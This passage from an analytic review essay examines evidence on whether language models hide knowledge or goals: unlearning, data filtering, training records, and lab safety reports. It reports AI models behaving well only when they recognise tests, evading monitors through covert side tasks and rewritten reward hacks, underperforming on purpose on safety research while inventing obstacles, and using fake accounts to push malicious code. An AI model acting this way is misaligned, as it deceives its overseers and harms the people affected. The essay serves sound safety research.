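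Facts that return in this test were in the weights, but others may remain there without returning. Deeb and Roger expect the test to fail if a model hides each fact in a different place, because uncovering some would not uncover the others. In one harder case they tried, where a model had learned to hide only certain people's birthdays, its accuracy on the hidden ones still rose from 35% to 83%. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't be split into independent facts.

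Later work supports the distinction between hiding knowledge and removing it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on material it was meant to forget can fall to 0% even though the information can still be fully restored from its internal representations.

### What the attempt to forget leaves behind

Unlearning changes a model's weights, and those changes can also reveal what the model was meant to forget. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three such models with their alarm, which monitors the main directions of the weight difference. The alarm flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95.42% of conversations about harmful content in a model trained to scramble its own processing of such content. In an RMU model that was supposed to have forgotten hazardous biology and hacking, it flagged only 36.21% of conversations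 about those subjects. It flagged at most 1.79% of ordinary conversations.

For the first model, many of the general conversations with the most extreme readings were about Harry Potter, so an auditor who didn't know the topic could have guessed it.

This shows what the unlearning affected, but not whether the knowledge is still there. A further experiment gives better evidence of that. Zhong and Raghunathan intervened along the same directions and recovered about 77% of the RMU model's original score on WMDP-Bio, and about 39% of its original score on a similar test of hacking. Such attempts worked least well on the Harry Potter model. The strength of the alarm is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge a model retains, since the alarm was weakest for the RMU model and strong for the Harry Potter one.

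### Models that never read the text

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents.

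A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' scores either, but it quickly undid the best of the safeguards added after training.

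Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing this safeguard would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle may be obtaining that text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. For protein models, most of the relevant data is public, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing a filter would cost under $80.

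The filtered models also did well when a passage containing the answer was in front of them. *UnUnlearning* (2024) had already argued that even perfect removal can't prevent this. Filtering can therefore support the third claim while the fourth is false, at least for anyone who can find the right passage. (Such a person may not need the model much.)

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small part of the training text, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

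Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

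Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and also used some of them during training to push the model away from predicting such text. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed about 2 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model. This was 20 times as much as a model trained with filtering alone needed, but only 0.01% of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues reported far larger numbers, but they measured answers to questions about another subject, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A claim that a model "could not quickly relearn" something needs to state the amount of text and the test used.

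### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. If a collection held 100,000 hazardous documents, the filter would miss 2,000 of them and remove about 125,000 harmless ones.

Shilov and colleagues therefore let the model read the hazardous text but confine what it learns to certain weights. They reserve some neurons and attention heads for the hazardous subject. Text labelled as hazardous can change only the reserved weights, and the model must process text labelled as harmless without using them. Unlabelled text can change any weight, but hazardous text that nobody labelled still mostly changes the reserved ones, because those already handle the subject. After training, the researchers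 set the reserved weights to zero.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, with a separate module for each of several subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the data. When half the training data had no labels, removing modules worked better than filtering. Without the modules, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Even 60% is far from ignorance, although some of that performance probably comes from general skill with language.

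Knowledge that a model already has seems harder to move. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to relocate hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a finished model. After those parts were removed, the other weights still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points of the WMDP-Bio score and needed further clean-up.

These methods would make an auditor's work easier, because the developer decides in advance where the knowledge should be. The auditor would still have to test the remaining weights, since some of the knowledge could have ended up there despite the labels.

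### Is a training record better evidence than inspection?

A search of a finished model can fail to find knowledge, but it rarely gives a reason to expect the knowledge to be missing. A record showing that the training data contained nothing about the subject provides one. For obscure facts that nobody could guess, such a record is probably the best available evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

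Filtering the training data is weaker evidence that a model lacks knowledge it could infer. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that passed a filter. A more capable model may also infer things that a model with 6.9 billion weights could not.

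The record also has to be complete and true. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same weights. The weights alone therefore can't prove which examples a model trained on, and the paper concludes that a developer who claims to have removed an example must provide evidence of the procedure. This argument has less force for dangerous knowledge, because two models with identical weights have the same knowledge even if they trained on different examples, so the record matters only as evidence about the weights.

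Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose ways for an outsider to check a developer's training record. For example, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use, and the outsider checks whether the model briefly fits recent examples too closely, as models tend to do. These checks caught all the known attacks from earlier work on faking training records. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't fully known beforehand. A claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge also needs proof that the model did *not* use certain data, and the same paper notes that this is still an open problem.

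Published records are much less detailed than this. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and explicit content, but leaves filters for individual harms to future training. Nobody could use such a record to argue that a model lacks a particular kind of dangerous knowledge.

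Records are more useful when combined with a relearning test. Deeb and Roger point out that relearning speed is hard to interpret alone, because nobody knows how fast a model without the knowledge would learn. A model that never read the material can be used to measure this. In an experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model trained without Wikipedia's biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology text to predict it as well as an ordinary model. An RMU model needed only 13 million, so it must have kept much of what it had learned. The model with its reserved weights set to zero needed 92 million, about as many as the model trained without the articles.

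But slow relearning can have another cause. Glarou and Jaggi's model relearned far more slowly than one that had only been through filtering. Their model may have known less medicine to begin with, but its training may also have made the subject harder to learn. Slow relearning supports the fourth claim in either case. To use it as evidence for the third, an auditor would have to know that the developer had not trained the model to resist relearning, which the auditor would again check in the training record.

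## What have laboratories concluded from looking inside their models, and did reviewers agree?

Laboratories release models before anyone has settled questions about the models' knowledge and goals. Anthropic publishes two kinds of document about these release decisions. Each new model comes with a system card that reports its test results. In a risk report, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months, the company also covers security and monitoring, and argues that its models as a whole are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic uses evidence from inside its models in both documents.

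### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. Neel Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic then subtracted a direction representing "this is a test" from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

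The causal claim here is that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. The evidence is very coarse, consisting of one direction with no explanation of how the model recognises a test or how this changes its decision. More detail would not have helped much. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that simple steering worked better in this case than more complex methods.

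Neither 0% nor 8% is the rate of bad behaviour in ordinary use. The steering only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, so the rate without any recognition might be higher than 8%. It might also be lower, because subtracting a direction can make a model less careful in general. One way to check is to subtract random directions of the same length. If those raised the rate just as much, the increase would have little to do with test recognition. But even a rough result is a good reason not to treat 0% as evidence that the model is aligned.

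### The February 2026 case for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". The argument is mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and much of it concerns what Anthropic calls dangerous coherent misaligned goals. A model with such a goal would pursue it across many kinds of work and take opportunities to keep people from finding out. Anthropic makes three claims:

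- A model trained by its current methods is unlikely to acquire such a goal.
- Its tests found no evidence of one in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide one from those tests.

Anthropic does not consider any of these sufficient alone. Interpretability contributes mostly to the third. Researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model's internals, partly by hand and partly with AI agents. Anthropic thinks it likely, though not certain, that they would have caught a coherent goal that was active in many contexts. It does not think they would have caught misalignment that appears only in contexts they did not study. These are judgements about the thoroughness of the search, and Anthropic gives no measured detection rate.

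Anthropic again used steering, this time to try to suppress the model's recognition of tests, and ran most of its important tests both with and without it. The steering was one of seven measures to make the tests more realistic. Another was to reject simulated messages that looked fake.

The rest of the evidence for the third claim comes from the model's behavior rather than its internals. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had, and deleted files by accident. Anthropic takes this as indirect evidence that the model is too unreliable to conceal a goal across a very large number of monitored interactions. In one test, researchers told the model to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main job. The model succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor was reading its reasoning.

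That figure is reassuring about goals that require repeated success, but not about goals that require only one success. If attempts are independent, a model that had to succeed three times in a row would do so about 0.6% of the time (0.18³ ≈ 0.006), and a coherent goal would probably lead to many attempts. But a model that needed to succeed only once, in some unusual situation, would have an 18% chance. Anthropic separately tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but the model attempted the task so poorly that Anthropic has no confidence in the result.

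Anthropic also considered evidence from training. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 the code for each environment in which Opus 4.6 learned by trial and error, and asked it to score how strongly each one rewarded seeking power or influence in the wider world. No environment scored above 18 out of 100, excluding a few where the grader failed to run.

Anthropic concedes that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment based on the model alone. It compares this to neuroscience, where researchers cannot yet rule out that a person is being deceptive. It also expects backdoors planted through the training data to be especially hard to catch. In its risk report, Anthropic therefore assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare forms of misalignment that nobody has found, and relies on monitoring and security to contain them.

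Without interpretability work on Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had six lines of evidence for its third claim instead of seven, and somewhat less confidence in the tests behind its second claim. It would probably have reached the same conclusion.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" over earlier models on many benchmarks. Anthropic used the model's internal features to help monitor transcripts from training. It also looked inside the model for signs that it suspected a test but did not say so, and found them in about 29% of the transcripts from its behavioural tests. Given its other evidence, Anthropic considered this rate low enough to keep trusting the tests.

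Whether 29% is low enough depends on which tests the model recognised. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests and recognises none of them. The tests are then strong evidence against any fault that appears on more than about 1 prompt in 330, because a fault that common would have shown up at least once with a probability of 95%. If the model recognised 290 of the tests and we discard those, the remaining 710 are equally strong evidence against a fault that appears on more than about 1 prompt in 240, so the loss is small if the discarded tests were similar to the rest. But the model may be most likely to recognise tests that offer a tempting chance to misbehave, since such chances look contrived. The remaining tests would then mostly lack that temptation, making them weak evidence of how the model behaves when tempted.

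Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic says it is "further reassured" about what to expect from its models in general by a limited amount of white-box work, which looks inside the model. It gives more space to its monitoring of training, which detected about 90% of the reward hacks in a test set. When Mythos Preview rewrote hacks to make them harder to detect, and could try up to 50 edits while reading the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the rewritten hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue.

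Some of Anthropic's claims in this update are about hidden reasoning but rest on behavioural evidence. Anthropic argues that the model does not use its written reasoning as a secret code, because the model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced that reasoning with a paraphrase. If the exact wording had carried a hidden message, the paraphrase should have destroyed it. This is an intervention, like swapping Texas for California, but it changes sentences and requires no list of features. It tests the claim directly, at least for mathematics.

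A second test is less convincing. Anthropic gave its models a password and told them never to reveal it, and an AI investigator tried to get it out of them. No recent model could keep the secret reliably over long conversations, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6. These results may not show that a model with a hidden goal would also give itself away, because the password was in the prompt. Anthropic says of its related tests of secret side tasks that having the secret in the prompt may make a model more likely to mention it. A goal that training had put into the weights might be easier to hide.

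Anthropic also found that a technical error had let the code that assigns rewards see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. This affects how much that reasoning can be trusted, because a model can learn to write reasoning that earns a high reward, whether or not it is an honest record. Internal evidence is useful partly because Anthropic says it does not train its models against monitors that read activations. A developer who rewarded a model for not triggering a deception probe might get an honest model, or one whose deception the probe no longer detects.

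### The August report and a disputed improvement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2, divides its case about misalignment into eight claims. The claim closest to hidden goals is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, the way it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Only the alignment assessment examines the finished models, so evidence from inside the models could contribute most there. Such evidence is at most one part of one of the four arguments, and the other seven claims are about matters such as the models' ability to act covertly, the harm from known faults, and the safeguards.

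Anthropic rates each of the four arguments as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. This is reasonable if the arguments can fail separately. Suppose two checks each miss a hidden goal one time in five. If their failures are independent, both miss it one time in 25. But if both fail in the same cases, such as when the model detects that people are watching, the second check adds nothing. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Even weak evidence from inside a model is valuable here, because it may fail for different reasons.

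The August report rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic gave recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. So the rating changed because of what models had done rather than what researchers had seen inside them.

That month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on incidents that occurred while it was testing Mythos 5. It had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)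 reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether the reason is better training or better recognition of tests. More runs of the same test would not settle this, because either would produce good behaviour. Suppressing the newer models' recognition of tests, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, might settle it. If the models still behaved well, that would count in favour of better training. If they became as aggressive as Mythos 5, and random changes to the activations had no such effect, recognition of tests would be the better explanation. Researchers would not need to know how the models plan an attack to run this experiment.

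### What METR concluded

METR first reviewed these arguments in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, drawing on evidence that Anthropic had not made public. It found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis.

The most critical review concerns Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that METR's best guess is that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and are not confident that Anthropic's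 methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also had the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR and Anthropic agree on the rating but not on how much the evidence shows. An argument from limited capabilities does not require any claim about a model's goals, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan will not do so, whatever its goals. METR's agreement is therefore not an endorsement of anything Anthropic found, or failed to find, inside its models.

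The agreement may also not last, because capabilities are growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examines the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

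For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but redacted nothing. For the November review, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. The October reviewers were therefore judging Anthropic's written argument and could not repeat the experiments. Anthropic may have better evidence than its report contains, although the examples it withheld made METR more worried.

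The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not usually make standardised safety claims that somebody could cleanly verify or refute. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If Cotra is right, it is premature to speak of outsiders "verifying" a safety case. For example, METR found the arguments for Anthropic's claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" weak, but Anthropic does not name a result that would show the claim to be false.

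### A disposition that OpenAI found from behaviour

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when helping with safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

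This claim is about a disposition, and OpenAI established it without describing any mechanism. The tasks were matched, so the framing is the likely cause of the difference. The description is coarse, with two variables, the framing and the quality of the work. Anyone with access to the model could check it by repeating the comparison.

But OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the model did worse on tasks it had ethical doubts about. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would trouble many people, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The doubts might cause the poor work, or some other feature of these tasks might cause both. On the ladder that Joshi and colleagues use, OpenAI has an intervention on the framing but only an association for the doubts. Researchers could test whether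 the doubts are the cause by suppressing the internal state that goes with them, leaving the task unchanged, and seeing whether the work improves. A developer needs to know this before choosing a remedy, because training the model to have fewer doubts would be a mistake if they aren't the cause, and perhaps even if they are.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Staff discovered it because they noticed something odd and then knew what to compare. Anthropic has reason to worry about missing similar behaviour. Deliberately poor work on safety research is the first path to catastrophe that it analyses in its February report. In one of its exercises, an automated audit caught 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had instructed a model to show. One of the three it missed was a form of passive underperformance on research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

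### Two laboratories change direction

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to understand models completely. In the DeepMind team's new approach, every project needs a proxy task, a task with a measurable result that stands in for the real aim. Nanda and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing something more complex only when those fail.

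They came to this view partly by working on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. They improved the usual scores for reconstruction and sparsity but did not know what a better score meant. Perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody could say how much error was acceptable for a given purpose. They learned more from testing specific predictions. One was that classifiers built from autoencoder features would beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, which mostly turned out to be false.

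At Anthropic, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026 discusses working at several levels of abstraction. This fits how the company has used internal evidence. It has used a single direction to suppress recognition of tests, features to monitor training, and natural language autoencoders to describe whole activations in sentences.

There is still a case for aiming at full understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers measure progress by performance on tasks, they will keep whatever beats methods that look only at inputs and outputs, since interpretability takes extra work, even if what they keep teaches them nothing about how the model works. A commenter on the DeepMind post adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely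 to pay off within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

The objection is strongest for dangers that nobody has thought of. A proxy task needs an answer that researchers can check, so it tends to measure how well a method finds things of a known kind. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features in order to catch unknown problems, and success on proxy tasks can't replace that. But without some task to measure progress, researchers who aim for full understanding can't tell whether they are getting closer, a problem the DeepMind team ran into in 2024. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that full understanding could be reached with enough time. Anthropic and METR had to judge Mythos 5 within months, and for decisions on that timescale the change of direction seems right.

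### Which evidence should persuade a decision-maker?

Even good internal evidence is of little use if the people who have to act on it do not accept it. Redwood Research, which studies how to safely use AI systems that may be untrustworthy, holds that alarms must rest on behaviour people can recognise. This view has merit. Suppose a probe for deception goes off and the company's leaders have to decide whether to withdraw a profitable model. Engineers who doubt the alarm can point to false positives on fiction and role-play, and they might be right. A transcript of the model setting up fake accounts to push malicious code is much harder to explain away, and people can understand it without knowing what a feature is.

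A position paper from May 2026 takes nearly the opposite view, that behavioural tests cannot verify what regulation now requires. This view is also persuasive wherever a rule requires the absence of something. Good behaviour in tests is not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective, as the 0% for Sonnet 4.5 illustrates.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different decisions. A single transcript that clearly shows bad behaviour can justify an alarm, but clean transcripts can't show that a model is safe, however many there are. The position paper's point about behavioural tests doesn't imply that internal evidence can show safety instead. Anthropic itself says that it can't yet make a definitive assessment from internal evidence, and METR did not think the whole case, including that evidence, was adequate. No laboratory could currently meet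 a regulator's demand for proof that a model has no dangerous properties.

Looking inside a model can also produce the kind of evidence Redwood wants. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, researchers steered the model by changing something inside it, then watched what it did. Somebody who distrusts steering can still read the transcripts in which the model misbehaved and judge whether the behaviour was bad. They can object that customers don't use the altered model. To answer this, the laboratory would have to find a realistic prompt on which the unaltered model does the same thing, and the altered model's transcripts at least suggest what kind of prompt to try.
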